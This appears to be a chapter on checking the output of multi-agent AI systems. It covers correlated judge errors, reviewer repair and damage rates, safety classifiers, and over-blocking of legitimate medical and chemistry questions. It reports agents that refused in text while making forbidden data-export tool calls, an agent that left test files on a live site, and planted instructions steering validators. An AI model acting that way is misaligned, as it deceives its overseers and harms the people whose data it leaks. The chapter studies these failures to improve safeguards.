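New evidence helps only if it bears on the possible error. Jin and colleagues asked five models whether a marked region lay to the left or right of an image's center, or above or below it, and had them judge a proposed answer. With no extra information, the models judged correctly in 48% of attempts. This rose to 57% when the researchers supplied the coordinate that settled the question. With a true but irrelevant coordinate, such as the region's height when the question was about left and right, it was 44%.

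Hiding the proposed answer, by contrast, gave the models no new evidence. They answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. They got 125 right (8%) and repeated a version of the same error 1,138 times (76%).

In Kohli's experiment, rephrasing the prompt for the same criterion, reversing the order of the labels or adding randomness barely changed the panel's number of effective votes, which stayed at about 2.2. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

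Validators that check for different types of error can together accept fewer wrong reports than independent validators would. Suppose half of all wrong reports contain a mistake in arithmetic and the other half misread a source. One validator catches all the arithmetic mistakes, another catches all the misreadings, and neither catches anything else. Each accepts 50% of wrong reports. If they were independent, both would accept the same wrong report 25% of the time, but here they never do. However, if one validator missed an error of its own type, the other would not catch it, and an error of a third type would pass both.

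Jin and colleagues' remedy, MirageCheck, narrows the check to one visible difference. A model first produces a rival answer and identifies a difference that would decide between the two. In a fresh call, the same model looks for that difference without seeing either answer, and what it observes determines the verdict. This reduced average false acceptance from 73% to 40%. But the reported balanced accuracy rose only from 55.5% to 61.2%, which implies that false rejections increased from about 16% to 38%. MirageCheck therefore improved the models' judgment somewhat, but much of the drop in false acceptance came from rejecting more answers, both correct and incorrect.

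Tools can make different kinds of errors from model judges. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, a rule-based checker erred only by rejecting correct answers, while the model judge was more likely to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one. A rule-based checker may therefore stop errors that a second model judge would miss, though it would also reject more correct answers.

Running the same deterministic tool twice on the same content gives the same result, so the second run adds no information. A tool can also share the generator's errors. If a model misinterprets a request and writes both the program and its tests, the program may pass because both contain the same mistake. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which 61.9% of repair tests written by language models were defective.

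### The Six Sigma Agent

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that relies on consensus among agents. It splits a task into small steps and has several agents, using different models, carry out each one. A program groups similar answers and takes the largest group, and a model picks the best answer within it. The paper reports that agents that are individually wrong 5% of the time together meet the Six Sigma manufacturing standard, which allows 3.4 defects per million opportunities.

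With independent errors, the chance that at least half of n agents are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, i) × 0.05ⁱ × 0.95ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = (n + 1)/2 to n

for an odd number of agents, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i agents are wrong. For five agents, P is about 0.116%. The formula counts every such case as a failure, although wrong agents that gave different answers might not form the largest group.

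The appendix states that the defect rates follow directly from this formula, so they are predictions rather than counts of observed errors. The paper also includes a formula for correlated errors:

error rate ≤ (1 − ρ) × P + ρ × 0.05

where ρ is the correlation. It describes agents that all succeed or fail together in a fraction ρ of cases and are otherwise independent. Patel and colleagues put the correlation between different model families at about 0.08. The last column of the table applies their formula to that value.

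| Agents per step | Error rate in the paper | Formula with independent errors | Formula with a correlation of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.11% | 0.116% | 0.51% |
| 9 | 0.008% | 0.0033% | 0.40% |
| 13 | 0.00034% | 0.00010% | 0.40% |

Thirteen agents would therefore make about 4,000 errors per million, not 3.4. Consensus would still reduce the error rate from 5% to 0.4%, a 12-fold improvement, but the paper claims a 14,700-fold one. Other forms of correlation give somewhat different results. If some steps are harder than others, as in Han's beta case, a correlation of 0.08 gives about 1,900 errors per million.

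All the paper's error rates for groups of agents, its 14,700-fold improvement, and its estimates of how many agents a developer needs hold only if the agents' errors are independent. The single-agent error rates of 5% and 1% don't depend on this, nor do the reported 80% cost reduction and 47% increase in response time.

Patel and colleagues conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of up to 0.99, but their formula would allow only about 0.00005 with 13 agents. They also state that a workflow of 29,400 steps could be 99.99% reliable at 3.4 errors per million steps. The correct number is about 29 steps, because 0.0001 / 0.0000034 ≈ 29.

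The system starts with five agents, not 13, and adds more only if the largest group contains less than 60% of the answers. Three out of five is exactly 60%, so under this rule three agents that made the same mistake would immediately outvote the other two. In the paper's examples, however, the system adds agents after 3–2 votes, and once after a 4–1 vote. Whether it followed the rule or the examples, it would not add agents if all five made the same mistake.

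## Revision: whether criticism leads to a better result

After the validator rejects a draft, the generator has to revise it, and the revision can fail to improve the draft even when the rejection was right. In many teams the validator therefore also acts as a reviewer, writing criticism for the generator to use.

Suppose the reviewing agent in the night-bus team can open the operator's accounts and notices that the €420,000 covers two years. It still has to describe the fault precisely enough for the writing agent to fix it, for example with "€420,000 covers two years, so the annual cost is €210,000" rather than "The cost looks high". The writing agent then has to correct the cost without changing anything that was already right. The 60,000 passengers were for one year, so if the agent halved that number too, the report would still give €7 per passenger.

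*Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026) examines agents that are revised after failing a task. It distinguishes diagnosis, a written account of the failure, from repair, which requires a later success on the same task. An agent can therefore fail again after a correct diagnosis.

### Four outcomes of a rejection

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, sorts rejections by what happens to the answer:

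- Repair: a wrong answer becomes right.
- Damage: a right answer becomes wrong.
- Ignored criticism: the answer stays the same.
- Miscorrection: a wrong answer becomes a different wrong answer.

Only repair and damage affect the number of right answers:

change in right answers = repairs − damage

Ignored criticism is harmless if the answer was right and a missed opportunity if it was wrong.

Miscorrection is common. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) studied debate and self-correction on mathematics and science questions, using models from four families. When a model distrusted an earlier answer, its new answer was wrong between 53% and 94% of the time, depending on the model, benchmark and method.

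### One set of answers, three reviewers

Tanveer had three models review the same 100 answers to olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had generated the answers, 52 of which were correct, and was also one of the reviewers. The others were gpt-oss-20b, a mid-sized model from a different family, and Llama-3.1-8B, which could solve almost none of the problems. Gemini revised each rejected answer once.

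| | Self-review | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | 41 | 27 | 2 |
| Right answers rejected, of 52 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Repairs | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Damage | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscorrections | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Ignored criticism | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |
| Tokens per problem (668 without review) | 2,207 | 3,511 | 1,353 |

Review by gpt-oss-20b raised accuracy by 12 points, which is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.0005). Self-review detected more errors but raised accuracy by only 6 points, which could be chance (p = 0.146). Review by Llama-3.1-8B doubled token use without changing any answers. Its reviews mostly restated the generator's reasoning fluently and marked it as correct, including one answer of 6 when the right answer was 133.

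Self-review would have done much more harm if the generator had followed it. The reviewer rejected 18 correct answers, of which the generator kept 15 and changed three, all to wrong answers. In one case, it changed the correct answer, 17, to 7 after the reviewer raised a mistaken objection about circles. If the other 15 had also been changed to wrong answers, final accuracy would have been 43%, compared with 52% without review. A low damage rate can therefore result from the generator not acting on the reviews, even when the reviews are poor.

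Tanveer concludes that the reviewers that detected more errors were less useful, but the reviewer that detected the fewest was also the least useful. Tanveer also argues that the difference lay more in which answers the reviewers rejected than in how well the generator revised them, citing similar miscorrection rates of 39% and 43%. These are shares of all rejections, including those the generator ignored. When the generator did change a wrong answer, it reached the right one in 9 of 32 cases after self-review and 12 of 24 after criticism from gpt-oss-20b. That difference could be chance, but the figures don't show that the two reviewers' criticism was equally helpful.

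The experiment is small, and it didn't test gpt-oss-20b as the generator. If that model could solve more than 64 of the problems alone, using it to write the answers would have been better than using it to review them.

### Precise criticism with little effect

In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of team on 4,181 competition mathematics problems, using gpt-oss-120b for every agent. One was a pipeline, in which a planner divided up the problem, a generator answered it and a reviewer either approved the answer or sent it back. The other was a discussion, in which three equal agents worked on a shared answer and could submit it only when all three approved.

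The reviewer's precision is the share of its warnings that point to a real error. Critique uptake here means the share of useful criticisms after which the team changes its answer.

| | Pipeline | Discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer precision | 86.1% | 64.4% |
| Critique uptake | 33.6% | 93.5% |
| Repair rate guided by the reviewer | 5.1% | 28.6% |
| Right answers kept despite a false alarm | 92% | 71% |
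| Right on first submission | 72.8% | 78.6% |
| Right after any retries | 85.2% | 89.2% |
| Tokens per problem | 400,000 | 616,000 |

The pipeline's reviewer was right more often, but the team got fewer problems right. In one run, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer, but the pipeline submitted the old one. Not always following the reviewer also protected the pipeline against false alarms.

Much of the difference in uptake comes from the rules. In the discussion, an objection blocked submission until all three agents approved, while the pipeline's generator could ignore its reviewer. Uptake doesn't explain the whole difference in results, because the pipeline's attempts at repair also failed more often. On problems where the first answer was wrong, the pipeline ignored the criticism 48.8% of the time, tried and failed to fix the answer 40.2% of the time, and fixed it 11.0% of the time.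 About 21% of its attempts therefore succeeded, compared with 35% for the discussion.

The researchers tried to raise the pipeline's uptake in two ways. Requiring the generator to acknowledge each criticism lowered uptake to 17.5% and final accuracy to 82.5%, perhaps because the generator could comply by writing a sentence without changing its answer. Placing the criticism directly in the generator's working context raised final accuracy to 86.3%, slightly above the original pipeline's, but uptake was only 22.7%. If uptake were the main cause of better results, this version should have been less accurate than the original.

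The same contrast between precision and uptake appeared in a smaller test with Gemma 3 models, but the systems ranked differently by accuracy. Yang and colleagues therefore measure uptake without treating it as a complete explanation of which team does better.

The final accuracies also depend on an evaluator with reference answers, which graded each submission so that the team could try again after a failure. A single agent with the same help improved from 57.4% on its first submission to 78.8%, using 48,000 tokens per problem. Most applications have no such evaluator, so the first-submission figures are a better guide for them.

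### Better prompts and added verifiers

Cemri and colleagues tried to improve two of the teams whose failures they had catalogued. They tested one of these, AG2, on 200 school mathematics problems. In the original AG2 team, one agent wrote Python code and another ran it. One change was a more structured prompt that told the model to verify its answer step by step. The other replaced the team with a Problem Solver, a Coder and a Verifier, and only the Verifier could end the conversation.

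The researchers first rewrote ChatDev's role prompts to give senior agents the final say and to make the tester look for unusual cases. They then added the review loop described earlier.

| | Original | Better prompts | New team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG2 with GPT-4 | 84.75% | 89.75% | 85.50% |
| AG2 with GPT-4o | 84.25% | 89.00% | 88.83% |
| ChatDev, 32 programs | 25.0% (8) | 34.4% (11) | 40.6% (13) |
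| ChatDev, short coding exercises | 89.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

With GPT-4, the better prompt helped, but the three-agent team with a Verifier made no significant difference (p = 0.4). With GPT-4o, both changes improved results significantly (p = 0.03), and the prompt did as well as the team.

The AG2 gains may not come from verification. Some problems omit information needed to solve them, and both the new prompt and the Verifier's instructions included an instruction to answer "None" in such cases, which the original prompt lacked. In one trace from the original team, the assistant repeatedly explained that a problem lacked information, and the other agent kept telling it to continue. Adding one sentence with that instruction to the original prompt could have fixed this without any checking.

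The ChatDev gains are larger but are based on few programs. Even if the review loop had made no program worse, five improvements out of 32 would not be statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.06). All these results come from GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the gains may differ in size with current models.

### Self-checking and independent review

A newer study, *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), tested 17 ways to add checking to a harness, the software around an agent that supplies its instructions and tools and decides when its work is finished. The study used seven coding models from 2026 on about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

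In some designs, the agent was told to check its own work at the start, during the run or when it tried to finish. In others, a separate reviewer, Qwen3.7-Plus, checked the work with a fresh context. The reviewer could run its own tests but not modify the work, so the original agent had to make any repairs. The table gives the range of average gains in percentage points.

| Type of checking | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench | Cost relative to no added checking |
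|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions at the start | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93 to 1.08 |
| Reminders during the run | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85 to 1.12 |
| Self-check at the end | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 | up to 1.76 |
| Independent review | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00 to 1.25 |

Independent review gave the most consistent gains at a modest cost, partly because the reviewer was a cheap model. The most expensive self-checks only rejected the agent's attempt to finish and told it to keep working. When the rejection came as a user message, the agent went on to change files in 86% to 96% of runs, but it still had to find any fault itself.

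Criticism improved the result in some runs but not in others. In one task, an agent had to write a search pattern for dates in log files. It tested the pattern and declared the task complete. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the network address, which the pattern missed. This gave the agent a failing example it could run, and it fixed the pattern. In another task, an agent that was asked to recheck its work uploaded test files to a live site and left them there, which made the task fail. In a third, the reviewer found a real fault in how a program handled cancellation, but the run reached its 45-minute limit before the agent had repaired it.

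The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a fresh context, because the reviewer was also a different model from the agents it checked. The reviewer apparently didn't need to come from a different model family, since Qwen3.7-Max, which is from the same family, gained between 10.7 and 19.0 points on Terminal-Bench, though little on SWE-bench. The researchers also chose the tasks partly by how often agents solved them without added checking, so the average gains might differ on a typical workload.

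### What the reviewer receives, and how often

Zhang and colleagues also varied what the reviewers saw. Some received only the task and the agent's changes, while others also received the full trace. The trace might reveal an untested assumption, but it could also lead the reviewer to repeat the agent's reasoning.

Giving reviewers the trace had mixed results. On Terminal-Bench, reviewers with the trace brought gains of 8.4 and 9.5 points, compared with 5.9 and 6.9 without it. On SWE-bench, the gains were 6.1 and 3.9 points with the trace and 5.1 and 6.6 without it. In a third test, people compared games and other visual products. They preferred the reviewed version to the unreviewed one by 21.2 percentage points when reviewers had only the changes, and by 13.2 when they also had the trace. Reading the trace raised the reviewer's cost by 29% to 43% on the two coding benchmarks. The researchers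 recommend giving reviewers the task and the changes by default. That is reasonable on cost, but the trace is also worth trying for command-line tasks like those in Terminal-Bench.

Repeating the review helped less each time. On Terminal-Bench, accuracy was 62.7% after one round, 65.6% after two and 66.1% after four. Combining the findings of four separate reviewers before a single revision gave 65.8%, at 1.33 times the total cost of using one reviewer. This pattern could arise because reviewers share some of their errors or because the agent can't repair some faults.

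### Reviewing the plan or the finished analysis

A reviewer can also intervene before the work begins. *HeurekaBench* (Panigrahi, Videnović and Brbić, 2026) tested both options with Biomni, an agent that analyzes biological data. Biomni answered 50 open-ended questions based on published studies of individual cells, and GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model running the agent | No reviewer | Review of the plan | Review of the finished analysis |
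|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.08 | 1.92 | 2.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 1.85 | 1.56 | 1.73 |

Reviewing the plan lowered the score with both GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3. A plan contains no results, so the reviewer had less evidence, and the reviewer's advice could divert an analysis that would have worked. Reviewing the finished analysis helped GPT-OSS-120B but not Qwen3.

The paper's summary gives the improvement as up to 22%, which comes from one run. The average over three runs is 15%.

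Panigrahi and colleagues also report that the final review mainly improved poor answers, and that with Qwen3 it made good ones worse. Some of this would happen without any reviewer. Scores depend partly on chance, so answers that score badly in one run tend to score higher in the next, and good ones lower. With GPT-OSS-120B, however, answers to questions that had started with good scores also improved slightly on average, so chance is a less likely explanation there.

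### Exam questions checked against case reports

These experiments mostly concern mathematics and programming. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applied review to written content, namely medical exam questions based on published reports of real patients. A Generator agent turned each report into a short series of multiple-choice questions. A Critic agent compared the questions with the report, judged whether they were accurate and difficult enough, and suggested specific changes. The Generator then revised the whole set. The system discarded any set that still fell short after 10 cycles.

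In a test on 200 case reports, physicians approved 84.5% of the Generator's output when it worked alone and 93.0% when it worked with the Critic. They approved 92.5% of the questions written by physicians. The Critic also reduced the share of questions that all three weaker models could answer, from 16.5% to 5.5%. The system kept a set only if the Critic rated every question in it accurate, yet physicians still rejected 7%. Both agents used the same model, o3, so they may have shared some errors.

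The Critic had the source document and applied explicit criteria, and the Generator had to produce a new version after each rejection. A reviewer of ordinary text may lack these advantages.

A third agent, the Judge, then checked each question twice, first against the case report and then for whether someone with only the exam could work out the answer. The second check matters because an accurate question can still be impossible to answer from the information provided.

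With the Judge added, the physicians' approval rate fell from 93.0% to 89.5%, although it was 98.4% for the questions the Judge had approved. Wang and colleagues explain the fall by saying that the Judge's reports helped physicians notice subtle flaws, which would mean that the 93.0% was too high. But the rate may have fallen simply because the Judge's rejections were counted as failures, not because physicians became stricter. If the Judge approved 182 of 200 sets and physicians approved 179 of those, the approval rate would be 98.4% for the sets the Judge approved and 89.5% for all sets. Under either explanation, the Judge was useful as a filter but did not repair any questions.

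### When a reviewer is worth its cost

The Critic raised the cost of producing questions from $35 to $222 per 100 case reports. If the approval rates refer to whole sets, the increase comes to about $22 for each additional set that passed, less than half the $45 it cost to have physicians write a set. By contrast, for each additional problem it solved, the mathematics pipeline used about 5.5 million more tokens than the single agent with retries.

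Whether review improves the results at all depends on how often the generator is wrong. Let e be the share of drafts that are wrong, R the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer's criticism repairs, and D the share of right drafts that it damages. The share of right drafts then changes by

eR − (1 − e)D

In Tanveer's experiment, self-review repaired 9 of 48 wrong answers (R = 18.8%) and damaged 3 of 52 right ones (D = 5.8%). At these rates, self-review raises accuracy only if the generator is wrong more than about 24% of the time. For a generator that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower accuracy by 4.5 percentage points.

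Review by gpt-oss-20b corrected 25% of the wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. At the same repair rate, a generator that is wrong 5% of the time would gain only 1.25 percentage points, and each repair would take about 230,000 tokens instead of 24,000. The real benefit could be smaller, because a better generator's errors may be harder to detect and repair.

Developers can estimate R and D by sending the same drafts through the team with and without the reviewer. Damage is hard to measure this way because it may be rare. If gpt-oss-20b's criticism damaged 1% of right answers, a test with 52 right answers would show no damage more than half the time. Yet that 1% would reduce the gain with the better generator from 1.25 points to 0.3.

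## Safety checks on generated content

A report can be accurate, well written and properly sourced and still harm someone. Suppose a passenger complains and the night-bus team's writing agent copies their name and home address into its report. A validator that compares the report with its sources will pass both details, because they are correct. A report can also be clumsy and misspell a street name without harming anyone.

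A safety check assesses the damage content could cause once someone receives it or a program acts on it, while a quality check assesses how well the content serves its purpose. The two overlap when a mistake is dangerous, such as a wrong dose in medical advice. But accuracy can also make content more dangerous. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) scores accuracy separately from safety, and its accuracy judge compares each response with an "expected unsafe answer", so a high accuracy score means that the response conveys the harmful content. The judge is also told that the question may look harmless.

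Whether content is harmful can depend on who receives it. A doctor may need a patient's records, while a salesperson at the same company should not have them. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) therefore uses rules that depend on the user's role as well as the tool and its inputs.

Harmless parts can also combine into something harmful. One paragraph might list the stops that are empty after midnight, and another might list a particular driver's shifts. A reader could combine the two to work out when and where that driver is alone. Cartagena and Teixeira cite an experiment in which sequences of individually harmless tool calls achieved a harmful result more than 90% of the time. A validator that examines each paragraph or call separately can't detect this.

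### The Commander, the Writer and the Safeguard

AutoGen's supply-chain application, described briefly at the start, checks code before running it. One of the example questions is what would happen if a coffee company stopped shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2. Wu and colleagues describe these steps:

1. The Commander receives the question and passes it to the Writer.
2. The Writer produces code that sets shipments on that route to zero.
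3. The Commander sends the code to the Safeguard, a language-model agent that looks for information leaks and malicious code.
4. If the Safeguard clears the code, the Commander runs it and asks the Writer to interpret the result.
5. The Writer answers that the total cost would rise by 10.5%, and the Commander gives this answer to the user.

If the Safeguard rejects the code or the code crashes, the Commander returns the problem to the Writer with the details. The cycle repeats until the user has an answer or time runs out.

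The Safeguard checks the code at the right moment to prevent damage, but it doesn't check whether the code answers the question. If the Writer's code stopped shipments from supplier 2 by mistake, it would be safe but give the wrong answer. The Safeguard also doesn't check the Writer's later interpretation. In a small user study, the system answered 8 of 10 questions correctly, and the Safeguard was not designed to catch the other two errors.

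Returning the code to the Writer makes sense when the Writer has made a mistake. If the user's request is malicious, however, each new attempt gives the Safeguard another chance to miss unsafe code. If it misses 10% of unsafe programs and the attempts are independent, at least one of three attempts will pass 27% of the time. A developer could instead end the run after a serious objection.

Wu and colleagues compared separate Writer and Safeguard agents with a single agent that both wrote and checked the code, using 100 coding tasks, half of them unsafe. The separate agents raised the F1 score for detecting unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo.

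F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe programs that the validator flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a validator flags 45 of 50 unsafe programs and 5 of 50 safe ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 90%. But if only 1% of programs were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of about 8% and an F1 of about 15%. Precision and F1 scores from a test in which half the programs are unsafe therefore don't apply to applications where unsafe code is rare.

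The gain was much smaller with the stronger model, and both models date from 2023, so it may be smaller still with current models. The test also did not include a single agent that wrote the code in one call and checked it in another, so it does not show whether a second agent was needed.

### Prompted agents, trained classifiers and fixed rules

The Safeguard is a prompted safety agent, a general model with instructions about what to reject. A developer can change its policy by editing the prompt. A content classifier, or guard model, is trained on labelled examples to return a verdict or a score. A fixed rule is ordinary code that blocks whatever matches a condition.

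*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested prompted models and trained guards on the same items from seven safety benchmarks. About half of the items were harmful. The table gives results for four of the prompted models.

| Prompted model | Harmful items missed | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.7% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.4% | 9.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 54.1% | 9.8% |

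Gemma and Llama missed almost the same share of harmful items, but Llama flagged three times as many harmless ones. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag" in the prompt, the model's tendency to flag too much or too little reversed in 4 of 12 tests.

All four trained guards flagged fewer harmless items than the average prompted model, which flagged 32.9%. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful items, and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because its policy covers only four types of harm. ShieldGemma blocked more than 98% of harmful medical questions in *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), so a guard's results on one kind of harm do not reliably predict its results on another.

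*TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on final responses, 45% of which were unsafe. F1 scores ranged from 34.7% to 86.1%, and an OpenAI safeguard model that applies a written policy scored 81.4%. The guards were much worse at quoting the passage that justified their verdict. The best scored only 13.7% for overlap with the passages annotators chose. A guard may therefore correctly reject a response without giving the generator useful information for repairing it.

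Cartagena and Teixeira measured how often fixed rules raised false alarms in 3,887 runs with legitimate requests. The rules flagged 3.8% of the runs, ranging from none with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 14.2% with DeepSeek V3.2. Some of these flags were reasonable. In one run, DeepSeek had already retrieved the setting the user wanted, then requested the entire configuration, which would have exposed secrets.

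When the rules blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from tool results, the share of runs that leaked personal data into the reply fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before, so the protection came from the blocking rather than a change in their behavior. The same rules defined which actions counted as forbidden, so the experiment could not reveal harmful actions that the rules missed.

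A rule works well for harm that code can recognize, such as a report addressed to someone outside the council, but deciding whether a paragraph humiliates a named driver requires a model or a person. Models may disagree about such cases. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), two LLM judges from different model families largely agreed on how often models refused harmless requests, but differed substantially on how often models complied with harmful ones.

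### Filtering a draft reply

A safety filter can check the user's question, the draft reply or both. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compared these options using Jev, the model described earlier that returns a probability but no text. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small model, generated the replies. Of the 970 test questions, 250 were harmless, but many of these contained words that might trigger a filter.

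One version blocked any question that Jev rated at least 50% likely to be harmful. A tiered version blocked questions rated at 90% or more and allowed those below 30%. For questions in between, the generator wrote a reply, and Jev checked it before the user could see it.

| | No filter | Question filter | Tiered filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions answered, of 720 | 527 (73.2%) | 17 (2.4%) | 40 (5.6%) |
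| Harmless questions refused, of 250 | 3 (1.2%) | 27 (10.8%) | 10 (4.0%) |

Checking the reply can help. For example, the question filter blocked "What is suicide?", but Jev rated the reply only 3% likely to be harmful, so the tiered version delivered it. Both versions blocked a question about how to choke an opponent in judo.

The tiered filter refused fewer harmless questions because it treated questions more leniently, even though checking drafts added refusals. Jev checked 79 drafts and blocked 13, of which 7 were harmful and 6 were safe. Without this check, the same tiered thresholds would have allowed 47 answers to harmful questions instead of 40, and refused 4 harmless questions instead of 10. Because the check blocked almost as many safe replies as harmful ones, it was worthwhile only if delivering a harmful reply was at least about as bad as withholding a safe one.

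Many chat services display a reply while the model is still generating it, so they can't check the whole text first. *Exstill* (2026) describes how Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers handle this. The first version scored the reply token by token and stopped it once the score crossed a threshold, though the user might already have read the beginning by then.

That version judged the reply without the user's request, as Jev did. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that it could miss harm that was clear only from the request and reply together, and harm spread across parts that looked innocent. Their replacement reads both the request and the reply. Testers found 2 serious weaknesses in 226,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. This is about half the rate, but two cases are too few to rule out chance.

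A later version added a first check that uses little compute and sends only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that uses more. This version flagged 0.05% of production traffic, compared with 0.38% for the original system. These classifiers cover mainly a narrow set of extreme dangers, so a general content filter would probably flag more.

Tests of a safety filter can also overstate how much it adds to a model that already refuses many harmful requests. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that all seven main monitors tested caught a larger share of the requests the model refused than of those it answered.

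### Where agents fail in GuardianAgentBench

*Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 580 scenarios in areas such as customer service, e-mail and finance. Each scenario specified the correct tool calls, and a run succeeded only if both the calls and the final response were right. The best of six models, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 74.8 out of 100 in its best configuration.

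Most of the failures on this benchmark are reliability problems, although it is presented as a test of safety. The largest category for every model was leaving out a required tool call, such as creating a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. These omissions made up 46% to 57% of failures for Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 Pro. Repeating calls and choosing the wrong tool were more common in some other models. Longer tasks were also harder. Claude Opus 4.5's average score fell from 82.3 on tasks with one round of tool calls to 51.2 on those with seven.

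The researchers then added three guards that ran before each round of tool calls. One checked the inputs, one looked for required tools that the agent had skipped, and one looked for unnecessary calls. If a guard found a problem, the agent received an explanation and could revise its plan up to twice. If the problem remained, the system blocked the call and alerted a person.

With Claude Opus 4.5, the guards turned 30 of 151 failures into successes (19.9%) and 2 of 429 successes into failures (0.5%), raising the success rate from 74.0% to 78.8%. The other 121 failures may have remained partly because the guards run only when the agent proposes a call. If the agent skips the last required call and answers instead, no guard runs.

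Claude Sonnet 4.5 created the scenarios, powered the guards and graded the results, so the guards and the grader may have judged runs by the same standard. The grader's results matched human judgments in 56 of 60 sampled cases. At the same error rate, the grader would misgrade about 39 scenarios in the full benchmark, more than the net gain of 28. Many of those errors would affect runs with and without guards equally, so they don't cancel the gain, but they make its exact size uncertain.

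### Harm done before the final message

A validator that reads only the final message can't prevent harm that an agent has already done with its tools. For example, an agent in the night-bus team could e-mail the passenger survey, with names, to a newspaper and then write a harmless report. The report could pass every safety check, and blocking it would not recall the e-mail.

Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model can refuse a request in its text while carrying it out through tool calls. In one example, a model asked for confidential clinical data said that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also made tool calls to request the data and export a document. A check on the text alone would count this as a refusal. Even when the system prompt told models to verify that each action was authorized, the researchers found 219 such cases in about 4,500 runs across six models.

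Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, found a similar gap between chat and tool use in five open-weight models. They took harmful requests that a model had refused in ordinary chat and gave it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, 10% to 52% of these led to an unsafe tool call. A model's refusals in chat are therefore weak evidence of how safely it will act as an agent.

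To prevent this kind of harm, the program has to check each action before it happens, as the Commander does with code. For risky actions, it can also require a person's approval.

### Text that influences the validator

A validator often reads text from people or websites the developer has no reason to trust. If the validator is a language model, this text can influence its verdict, because the model receives its instructions and the text it is checking in the same context. A document might contain instructions aimed at the validator, or merely a statement that it is approved.

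One of GuardianAgentBench's test conditions plants instructions in tool results. A classifier trained to recognize harmful content may miss them. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of planted instructions, with similar rates of false blocking (9% and 10%).

An LLM validator may follow instructions contained in the text it is checking. Developers can limit the damage by giving the validator only the tools it needs and letting it return only a fixed set of verdicts, though neither measure guarantees that the verdict is right. A fixed rule can't follow instructions in the text, but it may miss harmful content phrased in words the rule doesn't cover.

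### Over-blocking

Over-blocking occurs when a safety check rejects safe content. It often affects people whose legitimate work involves dangerous subjects. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma both blocked more than 98% of harmful questions, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of harmless clinical questions, compared with 1.3% for ShieldGemma.

Specialist questions can be much harder to classify than ordinary ones. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first version wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so better models may reduce the problem.

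Over-blocking, like other false rejections, matters more when harmful content is rare. OLMo-2-7B does best in Hu's cost comparison when at most 5% of content is harmful, because it raises few false alarms. But at 5%, it would still block about four harmless items for every harmful one it caught.

Blocking content can also make people less safe. If passengers have been assaulted at two night-bus stops, the council needs to know before it decides whether to close the route or improve the lighting. A filter that reacts to descriptions of violence could remove any mention of the assaults from the report.

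## Release: who decides that the content goes out

A validator can find a serious fault in a report and the user may still receive it. The outcome depends on the release rule, the part of the program that turns validators' verdicts into an action. For the night-bus report, there are five main possibilities:

| Outcome | What the council receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deliver | The report | Every check passed |
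| Deliver with a warning | The report and a note on what is uncertain | Nothing confirms that the taxi service caused the fall in passengers |
| Revise | Nothing yet | The accounts show that the cost covers two years |
| Block | A notice that there will be no report | The request was for a driver's home address |
| Refer to a person | Nothing until the person decides | Validators disagree about whether a passage humiliates a driver |

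A validator whose verdict doesn't affect the outcome only gives advice. The reviewer in the mathematics pipeline described earlier could only advise, and in one run the pipeline ignored its corrected answer and submitted the old one. Advice may be enough for matters of style, but not for personal data, because the generator could ignore the advice and the report would go out with the passenger's address in it.

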